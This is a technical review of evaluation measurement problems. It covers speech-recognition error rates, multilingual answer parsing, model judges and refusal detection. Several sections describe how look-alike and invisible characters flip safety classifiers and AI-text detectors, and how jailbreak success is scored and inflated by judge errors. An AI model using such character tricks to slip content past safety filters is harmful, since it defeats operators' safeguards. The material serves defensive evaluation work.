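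A normalizer can penalize correct transcriptions or forgive real mistakes, so a lower WER is poor evidence that it is better. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) tested their own scoring software on 52 languages. The average WER was 43.4% with a common library's normalizer, 39.6% with Whisper's and 35.7% with theirs, and they present the reductions as an improvement. Some of the reduction surely is, since their software stops penalizing a compound word for a missing space or hyphen. But they report no check of how many real mistakes it now forgives, and Whisper's normalizer, which deletes vowel signs, would also do very well on the same test in Indic languages.

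Even in English, where the normalizer works well, WER counts every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, December 2026) reports a test with 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper got 87.31% of those details right and Parakeet got 78.81%. The leaderboard now shows this accuracy score next to the WER.

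### Code points, characters and words

Counting errors by character avoids some trouble with word boundaries. The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula as WER with characters in place of words, and Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports it for its comparisons across languages. But a character can mean a code point or a visible character. If a system writes दान for दिन, the error rate depends on the unit:

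| Unit | Reference | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | द + vowel sign + न | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Visible characters | दि, न | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Words | दिन | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Words after Whisper's basic normalizer | द, न | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Moe and Roald built Stringalign, a Python library, to make these choices explicit. They compared it with six existing tools on the text "That was close!" with a line break after "was" and an emoji at the end. The transcript lacked the emoji and the space before it. Tools that count visible characters found 2 errors in 17, a CER of 11.8%. Tools that count code points treated the emoji as three characters and found 4 errors in 19, or 21.1%. The WER was 25% when a tool split words at any white space and 33.3% when it split only at ordinary spaces, because "was" and "close!" then counted as one word. Two tools ignored the emoji and reported no word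 errors.

The differences were also large on real data. For the same transcripts of 378 scanned pages of historical documents, the tools' WERs ranged from 34.5% to 51.2%. Dinglehopper produced the lowest figure. It averages the pages differently and, more importantly, treats certain look-alike characters as equal, using an undocumented list. When Moe and Roald applied that list in Stringalign, the two tools' CERs matched on every page.

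They advise evaluators to decide whether to merge look-alikes or keep them apart based on how the model should handle them, which depends on the model and its use. A program that reads scanned pages may be unable to tell a Latin "a" from a Cyrillic one, so merging them can be fair. In a transcript that people will search, the wrong letter is an error even though readers can't see it. Stringalign applies only NFC by default, but users can choose to merge look-alikes with Unicode's official lists or a custom one.

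Moe and Roald say they know only Latin scripts and that their work hasn't focused on others. The standard rules for finding word boundaries work for many languages in Latin, Arabic or Devanagari (the script of Hindi), but not well enough for many Asian languages in other scripts.

### Answer letters in other scripts

Multiple-choice tests in other languages run into the opposite error. A model that answers a question in Arabic may write its choice as ب, the second option letter, while the gold answer is "B". NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) contains a function that converts such letters before comparison:

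| Script | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | أ | ب | ج | د |
| Bengali | অ | ব | ড | ঢ |
| Full-width, sometimes used in Japanese | A | B | C | D |

Without the conversion, the grader would reject every correct answer in these letters. A model that always used them would score zero, while a model with no more knowledge that used Latin letters would lose no points. NFKC could replace the last row, because it turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. It can't replace the other two, because ب and B are different letters that match only by exam convention.

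The extraction rule, which runs first, looks for the word "answer" in many languages and then for an option letter. For Arabic it accepts any character in the Unicode range from أ to د, which includes the plain ا, without the small hamza sign on top. The conversion function doesn't list ا, so if a model leaves out the hamza, the grader extracts its answer and then marks it wrong. The grader also rejects the reply الإجابة: الخيار ب ("Answer: option B"), because the rule takes the first letter after the colon, which is the ا that begins the word for "option".

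The rule recognizes उत्तर, the Hindi word for "answer", but doesn't accept Devanagari option letters after that word, so it finds nothing in a reply that uses one. English tests would not reveal any of these gaps.

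## Safety classifiers and look-alike characters

Whisper's basic normalizer deletes characters that matter. Many trained classifiers have the opposite problem, because they process every character, including ones that a person can't see or can't tell apart. Changing those characters can change a classifier's verdict while the text looks the same on the screen. This problem affects safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless. Developers use them to filter the messages that reach a chatbot, and evaluators use them to count how many of a model's replies are harmful. The problem also affects similar classifiers that detect fraudulent emails or AI-written text.

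### How one character changes the verdict

A classifier reads tokens, and a tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word such as "payment". If a look-alike from another alphabet replaces one letter, the word no longer matches that token, and the tokenizer splits it into several shorter ones. An invisible character inside the word also breaks the match. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested the tokenizers of three widely used language models and found that text with look-alike letters needed 3.4 to 4.1 times as many tokens as the original. The classifier therefore receives fragments that it may never have seen together in training.

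Canonicalization removes the difference before the classifier reads the text. If c is the cleaning function and f is the classifier, then

c(x) = c(y) implies f(c(x)) = f(c(y)).

If two texts become identical after cleaning, they get the same verdict, however fragile the classifier is. This guarantee doesn't cover differences that cleaning leaves in place, and it also applies to texts that cleaning merges by mistake. Standard Unicode normalization doesn't merge look-alike characters from different alphabets, so the cleaning function also needs a table of look-alikes and a step that removes invisible characters.

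### A Polish safety classifier

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a small classifier that checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. For each type of alteration, they counted how many of the classifier's 2,600 decisions (one per category for each prompt) changed. They then repeated the test with a canonicalizer in front of the classifier.

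| Kind of change | Decisions flipped | Flipped after canonicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Extra spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The canonicalizer deliberately leaves missing accents alone, because the altered text no longer shows where they were.

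A flipped decision can be correct, since the classifier also made many mistakes on the original prompts, so the average F1 over the five categories is a better measure of the damage. It fell from 0.496 on the original prompts to 0.405 on the altered ones, and canonicalization raised it to 0.473.

Górski and colleagues caution that their test is a "partly closed loop". The canonicalizer reverses changes they made themselves, and they had also trained the classifier on three of the six kinds (look-alikes, digits for letters and missing accents). Without canonicalization, those three flipped 5.1% of decisions on average, compared with 12.3% for the other three. The changes may differ in severity, but training on some of them probably helped. The results show that the defence works against changes its designers knew about, but not how well it would work against someone who adapts to it.

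The test also can't show whether the canonicalizer makes the classifier flag harmless messages, because all 520 prompts are harmful.

### Human writers flagged as AI

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) studies nine programs that detect AI-written text and focuses mainly on false alarms. These detectors score each document and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Schools and employers use the results, so a false alarm can become an accusation of cheating.

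Earlier robustness tests usually altered the AI-written documents and compared them with untouched human ones. But human text also picks up unusual characters, for example from formatting or grammar tools. Shill and Nandi therefore altered both. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI document above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If S is the detector's score, H the human documents, M the AI documents, and the subscript a marks altered versions, the two tests are

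one-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ)),

two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

One of the simpler detectors uses the average log-probability that a language model gives to the tokens, on the theory that AI text is more predictable. With invisible characters, its results on RAID, a standard collection of human and AI documents, were:

| Documents altered | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.752 |
| AI only | 0.996 |
| AI and human | 0.576 |

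The invisible characters raised the scores of all documents, so the one-sided test makes the detector look almost perfect when it was reacting to the characters. Shill and Nandi had set the threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, but at that threshold the detector flagged 98.5% of the altered human ones.

Shill and Nandi tested 162 pairings of a detector with a type of text change, including paraphrasing and swapped words, across two collections of documents. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of them, but none of those increases remained a significant gain in the two-sided test.

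A detector that does better on unaltered text can produce more false positives on altered text. With a small language model, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human-written documents containing invisible characters as AI-generated. With the larger pair of models that its developers recommend, it did slightly better on unaltered text but flagged 99.9% of the altered human-written documents. Two other detectors flagged almost none of the documents with invisible characters, whether they were written by humans or AI.

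These rates are probably far higher than an ordinary writer would face. The test altered the documents so heavily that they shared no three-character sequence with the originals, while a document pasted from a website may contain only a few stray characters.

Shill and Nandi solved the problem almost completely by removing the invisible characters, replacing look-alikes using a table and applying NFKC. This exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters, and the rest differed only because NFKC changed something in the original. The log-probability detector's false-accusation rate fell from 0.985 to 0.010, the rate the threshold was meant to give.

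### Why a longer table can be worse

Results for look-alike letters depend on the mapping table. Shill and Nandi compared a curated table of 47 characters, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek, with Unicode's full confusables list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin letters, digits or symbols. Their second document collection is DetectRL.

| | Curated table | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
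| Substitutions reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

On DetectRL, the full list reversed many more substitutions than the curated table. On RAID, it made four detectors flag more unaltered human text. The curated table already reversed nearly every substitution in RAID, so the full list could add little there and risked altering more ordinary text.

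The comparison of false accusations is slightly unfair to the full list, though. The full-list setting also repaired extra spaces between words much better than the curated table did, so it probably included a step that collapses them. When Shill and Nandi added such a step to the curated table, one detector made more false accusations, which makes four against one a better comparison than four against none.

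The damage occurs partly because the full list maps several different characters to the same letter. A look-alike of capital "I" becomes a lowercase "l", so the cleaned word is still misspelled. This is harmless in Unicode's skeleton test, which only compares two strings, but a classifier has to interpret the output. The Unicode Consortium warns in its August 2026 edition that the mappings "should definitely not be used" to normalize identifiers such as usernames, and describes the output as a hodgepodge of scripts.

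The order of the steps also matters, as it did in the DROP normalizer. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo found 31 characters that the confusables list and NFKC turn into different letters or digits. The list maps the old long s (ſ) to "f", which it looks like, while NFKC maps it to "s", the letter it represents. As a result, "teſt" becomes "test" if NFKC runs first and "teft" if the list is applied first. Shill and Nandi applied their curated table before NFKC, which is harmless for a table of Cyrillic and Greek letters but would cause errors with the full list.

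Running NFKC first also allows a much shorter table. Of roughly 6,565 entries in the full list, paultendo kept the 613 that still matter for usernames after NFKC. Moe and Roald describe another option, a narrower Unicode list of character pairs that often look identical when one designer draws both. None of the classifier studies here tested that list.

### When the table is too short

An incomplete table can also cause problems. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, studied emails in which a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. One of their classifiers, built with the CatBoost software, uses 35 measurements of each email, such as how often it mentions money or urgency. Another uses how often individual words and phrases appear. The results table shows the share of altered fraudulent emails that each classifier caught.

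| Look-alike table | CatBoost | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.72% | 98.55% |
| Small | 73.91% | 98.91% |
| Full | 93.12% | 98.91% |

Counting particular words is a form of string matching, so an altered "payment" probably goes uncounted. This would explain why CatBoost missed about half of the altered emails without a table.

The table barely helped the word-frequency classifier. The percentages fit a set of 276 emails, in which case the improvement was one email. This may be because the task was easy. An AI wrote the fraudulent emails, and the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, so enough unaltered words remained to tell them apart. On the whole test set, this classifier's AUROC was 1.0000. An easy task is a more likely explanation than Adjei and Ayivor's suggestion that changing one letter affects word counts less, because a changed letter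 turns a word into a different word for this classifier too.

The exact CatBoost figures may be unreliable, because another table in the same paper lists the share of altered fraud it caught as 97.31%. The comparison of look-alike tables also omits false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the full table caused more legitimate email to be flagged.

The two studies suggest that a table should cover the characters that turn up and little else. Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to the expected changes. New characters can turn up at any time, so someone has to maintain the table. The Unicode Consortium also changes its mappings between versions, so a score is reproducible only if the evaluator records the version.

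### Cleaning the training data

Mady and colleagues found that cleaning a classifier's training data can backfire, even if cleaning helps when the classifier is in use. They trained an AI-text detector on several collections, including RAID, which contains each document in its original form and in 11 altered forms. Three of those alterations change only characters or spaces, so cleaning turns the altered copies back into the original, and the usual removal of duplicates then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector never saw look-alike or invisible characters in training, so it could not learn to ignore them.

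The next table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, in percent, when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

| Training text | Text in use | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 95.28 | 11.05 | 1.12 |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17 | 85.78 | 73.80 |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98 | 96.98 | 96.98 |

Classifiers did worst when their training data was cleaned but the text they received in use was not. Training on raw text prevented most of the damage from look-alike characters. Cleaning the text in use as well removed the rest, but lowered performance on unaltered text by 0.19 points.

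The case against cleaning the training data is weaker if the text being checked is always clean. Across all kinds of text, the detector caught 94.52% when Mady and colleagues cleaned both and 96.57% when they cleaned only the text being checked. This 2.05-point gap could be due to chance, because they ran each combination only once, and three runs of another version of the system that differed only in random seed had spanned 10.68 points. Cleaning the training data also left about 35% fewer RAID texts, so the comparison reflects a loss of quantity as well as variety. Raw training data is still the safer choice, because it gives some protection if the cleaning step fails or misses a character.

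Cleaning text at inference time also helps detectors that haven't been trained for the task. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on text with invisible characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on text with look-alike characters. On other kinds of text, it changed AUROC by at most 0.025.

### What an uncleaned score measures

Because cleaning the text works, Shill and Nandi argue that a published result for these character changes measures whether someone cleaned the text, not how good the detector is.

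Their own results support part of this. The nine detectors behaved very differently when the text contained invisible characters, but all returned to their normal detection rates after the text was cleaned. A reader comparing robustness scores from a paper that cleans its text and one that doesn't could easily credit the wrong detector.

But a score on uncleaned text also depends on the classifier. Mady and colleagues' detector caught almost eight times as much AI writing in uncleaned text with look-alikes when it was trained on raw data. Without a look-alike table, the word-frequency classifier caught nearly twice as many altered emails as CatBoost. These differences matter when a classifier runs without cleaning or when the cleaning misses a character. An uncleaned score measures how well the classifier handles look-alikes on its own, which is useful as long as the report says the text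 wasn't cleaned.

### Where to put the cleaning step

A chatbot's operator has to canonicalize a message before classifying it. If the operator classifies the raw message and cleans it afterwards, the classifier approves one string and the chatbot answers another. The same mismatch arises if the classifier receives a cleaned copy while the chatbot receives the raw message. Both should therefore receive the same cleaned text, as happens in Adjei and Ayivor's design for its two main classifiers.

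When the classifier and the chatbot share the same cleaned text, the cleaning can't be too aggressive, because the chatbot has to answer from that text. If the cleaning strips accents, for example, the chatbot can't tell a user how Portuguese "avó" differs from "avô". An operator who wants heavier cleaning can apply it to a second copy and also run the classifier on that copy, leaving the shared text unchanged.

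The operator should also keep the original message. Without it, nobody can re-score old messages with a better table or examine a disputed verdict. The difference between the original and the cleaned text is also useful, and Shill and Nandi mention a detector that takes it as one of its inputs. But it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the text, since cleaning also changes some unaltered documents.

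### Harm to genuine text in other languages

Shill and Nandi worked only with English, as did Mady and colleagues. Cyrillic letters are nearly always out of place in English, but Russian is written in Cyrillic. Shill and Nandi's curated table would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the Latin letters "cop". Most Russian words contain some letters with a Latin look-alike and some without, so the table would turn them into mixtures of the two alphabets, which is the kind of text that cleaning is supposed to repair.

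Mady and colleagues' cleaning step would cause other errors. It removes a class of combining marks that includes several Hindi vowel signs, so कुल (kul, "total") would become कल (kal, "yesterday" or "tomorrow"). It also removes all invisible formatting characters, some of which are needed in certain languages. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. Sinhala needs a similar character to write "Sri Lanka" correctly.

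One way to limit the damage is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian alone but misses some altered words. Such checks don't work equally well in every script, however. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) examined watermarks in 40 languages that hide a signal in text by means of look-alike and invisible characters. A strict check for mixed scripts left 94% to 98% of the room for look-alike substitutions in Latin, Arabic and Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, but only about 65% in the scripts of South and South-East Asia. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence about how the check behaves in Tamil. (Watermarks are also a reason why a harmless text may contain such characters.)

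An evaluator can measure the harm without any altered text by running the cleaning step on ordinary documents in each language and counting how many documents and verdicts change. A native speaker can then judge whether the changed words still mean the same thing. A similar comparison would have exposed the problem with Whisper's normalizer before its release.

A full report of a classifier's robustness needs at least four scores, for unaltered and altered text, each with and without cleaning. Comparing the scores with and without cleaning shows how much cleaning worsens results on unaltered text and how much it improves them on altered text. Each score should cover missed cases and false alarms, with separate results for each language, because an average over mostly English documents could hide a cleaning step that makes the classifier useless in Persian.

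## Replacing string matching with a model judge

Many of the errors described so far arose because a correct answer took a form that the grader's author hadn't foreseen. A model judge can often avoid these errors because it compares the meaning of the reply with that of the gold answer. But judges make mistakes too, so replacing the rules with a judge only helps if the judge is wrong less often.

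Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested this on replies from 36 open-weight models to 15 benchmarks covering multiple choice, questions about a passage, and mathematics. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. A regex captured whatever followed those words, and a second rule compared it with the gold answer, using exact match for multiple choice, word overlap for questions about a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematics.

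To find out which replies were correct, the team had Nvidia's language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 label all of them. Eleven people then labeled a random sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels agreed with Nemotron's. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved replies that one could reasonably mark either way, and people misread slightly more replies than Nemotron did.

The study counted failures of extraction and comparison separately. When asked "What is the ISA?" about a passage, Llama-3 1B explained it correctly but never wrote "Final answer:", so extraction failed. On a geometry problem, Falcon-3 7B wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX box. Extraction worked, but comparison failed because the boxed 45 didn't match the gold answer "45". The table shows how many points each kind of failure added to or removed from a model's score, and how far the model moved in the ranking of 36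 models.

| Model and task | Extraction | Comparison | Total | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B, passages | −0.1 | −27.4 | −27.6 | down 4.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | down 13.3 |

Qwen-3 32B followed the required format almost every time but still fell about 18 places in the ranking. It probably wrote more than the letter, and the grader doesn't count "B) Paris" as a match for "B". Gemma-3 4B's own score had almost no error, but it rose six places because the grader lowered its competitors' scores. Larger models usually followed the format better. Llama-3 70B was an exception, and its score on the MATH benchmark was 73 points too low.

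The regex grader was right on 94.4% of replies to GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, and 73.3% of replies to MATH, where many are formulas. It used one reasonable set of rules, adapted from lm-evaluation-harness, and better rules could raise these figures. For example, a prefix match would accept "B) Paris", and a rule that extracts boxed answers would find the 45.

### A small trained judge

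The team's alternative is a judge with 210 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It belongs to the BERT family, whose models read a whole text at once and classify it instead of generating text. Given the question, the reply being graded and the gold answer, the judge returns a probability that the reply is correct. The team trained it on about a million of Nemotron's labels, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor.

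The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched Nemotron's. Gemma-3 12B is a general language model that the team prompted to act as a judge.

| Benchmark | Regex | Small trained judge | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| CoQA (passages) | 67.0 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| DROP (passages) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 |
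| AIME 2025 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

The last three benchmarks were not in the training data, so the judge learned something more general than the answers to particular tests. Training raised the share of MMLU labels matched by Qwen-3 0.6B, a general model three times the judge's size, from 50.2% to 94.3%.

There is an obvious objection to these results. The judge learned from Nemotron's labels and the test compares it with Nemotron's labels, so it gets credit for copying Nemotron's mistakes. The human checks limit how much this can matter. If people agree with Nemotron on a share ρ of replies, and a grader agrees with Nemotron on a share A, then the grader's estimated agreement with people is

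ρA + (1 − ρ)(1 − A).

The second term covers replies on which the grader and the people both disagree with Nemotron. On MMLU, with ρ = 97.5% and A = 98.5%, the estimate is 96.1%. The formula assumes that the grader's disagreements with Nemotron are unrelated to Nemotron's errors. Even if the judge had repeated all of those errors, it would still agree with people 96.0% of the time, far more often than the regex grader does.

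The AIME figures are weaker evidence than they look because the models solved only about 14% of the 2025 problems, so a grader that rejected every answer would be right about 85% of the time. Grader accuracy also varies widely between the models being graded, which the averages don't show. On Ministral-3 3B's replies to the 30 problems, the trained judge matched 56.7% of the labels and the regex grader matched 80.0%. A judge whose error rate differs between models can distort their ranking, as a regex can.

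Running the judge only when the regex finds no answer takes less compute than running it on every reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe this as an efficient compromise, but it raised accuracy on multiple choice only from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the judge graded everything. Most of the multiple-choice errors came from comparing the extracted answer with the reference, and this design never sends those replies to the judge.

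### Models that extract the answer

A more limited fix uses a model only to find the answer and leaves the comparison to a rule. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2024) presents a family of models trained to do this. On new kinds of questions, the smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.4% of answers correctly, compared with 74.4% for the best regex rules among three popular evaluation packages. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K was 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% depending on which of the three packages was used, and 80.2% with xFinder.

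Verdicts were more accurate than extractions. The regex rules found 74.4% of the answers but gave correct verdicts 88.7% of the time, because a wrong reply is still marked wrong when the rules extract nothing. The larger xFinder model, with eight billion parameters, gave correct verdicts 97.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4 as a judge and 88.4% when GPT-4 reasoned first.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested xFinder independently. Four people read 1,000 replies from eight small models to multiple-choice questions and recorded which option each reply chose, or that it gave no valid answer. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

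κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The table shows it multiplied by 100.

| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex (18 patterns) | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
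| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

The regex did almost as well as a person when the models had to answer in a required format. Both the regex and xFinder did much worse when the models reasoned freely, while people had little more trouble.

Replies without a required format are harder to grade but often better. When graded with xFinder, the models scored 1.7 points higher without the format requirement, and 2.5 points higher on science and mathematics questions. Scores on humanities questions differed little.

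Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can avoid much of this by letting models reason before a required answer line. On GSM8K, the models averaged 73.6% both when they could answer in any form and when they had to end with a "Final answer:" line. The average fell to 43.1% when the prompt allowed only that line, so most of the harm came from forbidding the reasoning. The required line did lower accuracy on CoQA, where it had to contain an exact quotation from the passage. Accuracy there was 76.5%, compared with 86.7% for free-form replies.

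### Extractors that answer the question themselves

Molfese and colleagues also found that when xFinder makes mistakes, it tends to extract an option where people see no valid answer. In one reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Other replies argued for several options in turn and called each correct.

The team built 1,000 examples of each kind. The larger xFinder model classified only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers as invalid. These replies were artificial, so the figures don't measure how often the problem affects ordinary scores. It is also debatable whether "Answer: B" after contradictory reasoning is invalid, since many human examiners would mark the B.

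In a further test, the team wrote replies that didn't choose any option, so the only correct output was "no valid answer". With one version of these replies, the larger xFinder model still named an option for 58.9% of questions from a corrected version of MMLU. That option was correct 68.2% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The extractor was evidently solving the questions itself and crediting the tested model with the answers. The smaller xFinder was correct in only 29.3% of such cases, so a more capable extractor can inflate the tested model's score more.

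### Asking the model to restate its answer

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) have the tested model extract its own answer. After the model reasons about a question, the evaluator sends back the question and the reasoning, followed by "Answer:". The model then writes a short answer without further reasoning. The evaluator can read this answer with a simple rule or compare the probabilities of the option letters.

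In a test of five extraction rules on MMLU with five reasoning models, the choice of rule changed which model came first. The smallest of three Qwen3 models came first under a strict rule, the middle one under a broader rule, and the largest after restating. Restating raised every model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for that model. People who checked 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed sided with the restated answer far more often.

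The method requires an extra run of the model, and the restated answer may differ from the original. DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. If restating only copied a conclusion, it shouldn't matter which model did it, so some of the extra points probably came from Qwen's own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both answering and restating.

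Restating also produces answers for the 3% to 7% of replies that reached the length limit before the reasoning ended. These answers help measure a model's knowledge, but a user would have received no answer.

Jo and colleagues also found that a score can depend heavily on which model is the judge. They had several models judge the same replies to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B's replies scored 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. A check of 100 replies showed that Qwen3-32B marked nearly everything incorrect and R1-Llama-8B marked nearly everything correct. Verdicts this uniform may come from a faulty prompt or a parsing error, since a program also has to extract the verdict from the judge's output. An evaluator would probably notice a problem at 3.1% but could easily accept 93.9% as a good result.

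### Counting refusals by looking for phrases

Safety tests often check whether a model refused a request. The simplest grader searches the reply for phrases from a list. One list, in *SCANS* (2024), includes "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "As an AI language model" and "It is illegal".

Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases can count a helpful answer as a refusal. If a user with a cold asks for a soup recipe, the reply "I'm sorry you're feeling ill! Here's a simple chicken soup" contains the listed phrase "I'm sorry." Matching can also miss a refusal. The reply "That's a question for your landlord" declines to answer a question about a lease without using any phrase on the list.

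How a missed refusal affects the score depends on the test. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, so in a jailbreak test a missed refusal counts as a successful attack and makes the model look less safe than it is. *XSTest* (2023) includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. On these prompts, a missed refusal makes the model look more helpful than it is.

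*XSTest* found that phrase matching preserved the ranking of the models it tested, but warned that someone has to adapt the phrase list to each model's wording. Later measurements support that warning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest's prompts, while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the 49 of 450 replies on which the human labelers disagreed, so they describe the easier cases.

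The list did much worse on a wider range of models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) sampled 200 replies from 32 models, and people classed 94 of them as refusals. A standard list of 31 phrases missed 41 of those refusals, most of which used indirect language, and wrongly flagged four other replies. It was right in 77.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.54. A trained judge was right in 90.0%, with a kappa of 0.80, almost the same as the agreement between people (0.81). *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of this judge, reported an agreement score with people of only 37.4% for keyword matching, compared with 83.8% for the best trained judge.

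Phrase lists work best when models refuse in stock phrases. *SCANS* found that its phrase list gave refusal counts close to human counts for two older models, partly because its method made their refusals more uniform.

### Not refusing is not the same as helping

Even a perfect refusal detector would be a poor measure of whether a jailbreak works. A model may agree to a request and then write something vague or incoherent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge that looks for useful content. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The final score is

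(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply with no useful content scores zero, just like a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared nine graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Four of them were:

| Grader | Average error (0 to 1 scale) | Correlation with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0.580 | −0.39 |
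| Language model asked only about refusal | 0.407 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.077 | 0.85 |

The phrase list tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain this with experiments showing that jailbreaks that overcome a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse. Asking a language model the same narrow question didn't solve the problem, as the second row shows. Most of the improvement came from asking about usefulness, which people were also rating.

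### What safety researchers use now

Several studies from 2026 replaced phrase lists with model judges. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses GPT-4o to classify replies to XSTest, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 with written rules for difficult cases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes a majority vote of three judges, which matched the majority vote of three people on 45 of 50 replies. In each of the other five, the panel labeled the reply a refusal, but two of the three people did not.

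Researchers who use a model judge still have to choose the definition of refusal it applies. The GPT-4o prompt counts a polite redirection as a refusal. The rules for Claude include a third category, "ambiguous", for replies that only ask for clarification. Refusal rates from studies with different definitions aren't directly comparable, however accurate the judges are.

Judges are also better at recognizing refusals than harm. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge's decisions on whether a model helped, deflected or refused agreed closely with those of two reviewers, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93. The kappas were only 0.56 and 0.50 on whether a request involved harm, because the judge flagged harm too often. *SARSteer* (2025) found a similar bias in 500 replies. Its judge missed three unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to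 explain the danger or suggest a legitimate alternative, so the judge was apparently reacting to the topic.

### The case against judges

The most serious evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared safety judges with human labels on 6,442 replies from adversarial tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, far below the agreement that StrongREJECT reported. According to the study, this happens because researchers validate judges on one kind of reply, but attacks and new models produce replies that read differently. Some response styles make a judge miss harmful content, so a model can look safer only because of how it writes.

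Some attacks benefit from a judge's false positives. Best-of-N tries many variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%,

even if the model never wrote anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N's reported success did owe a disproportionate amount to such errors.

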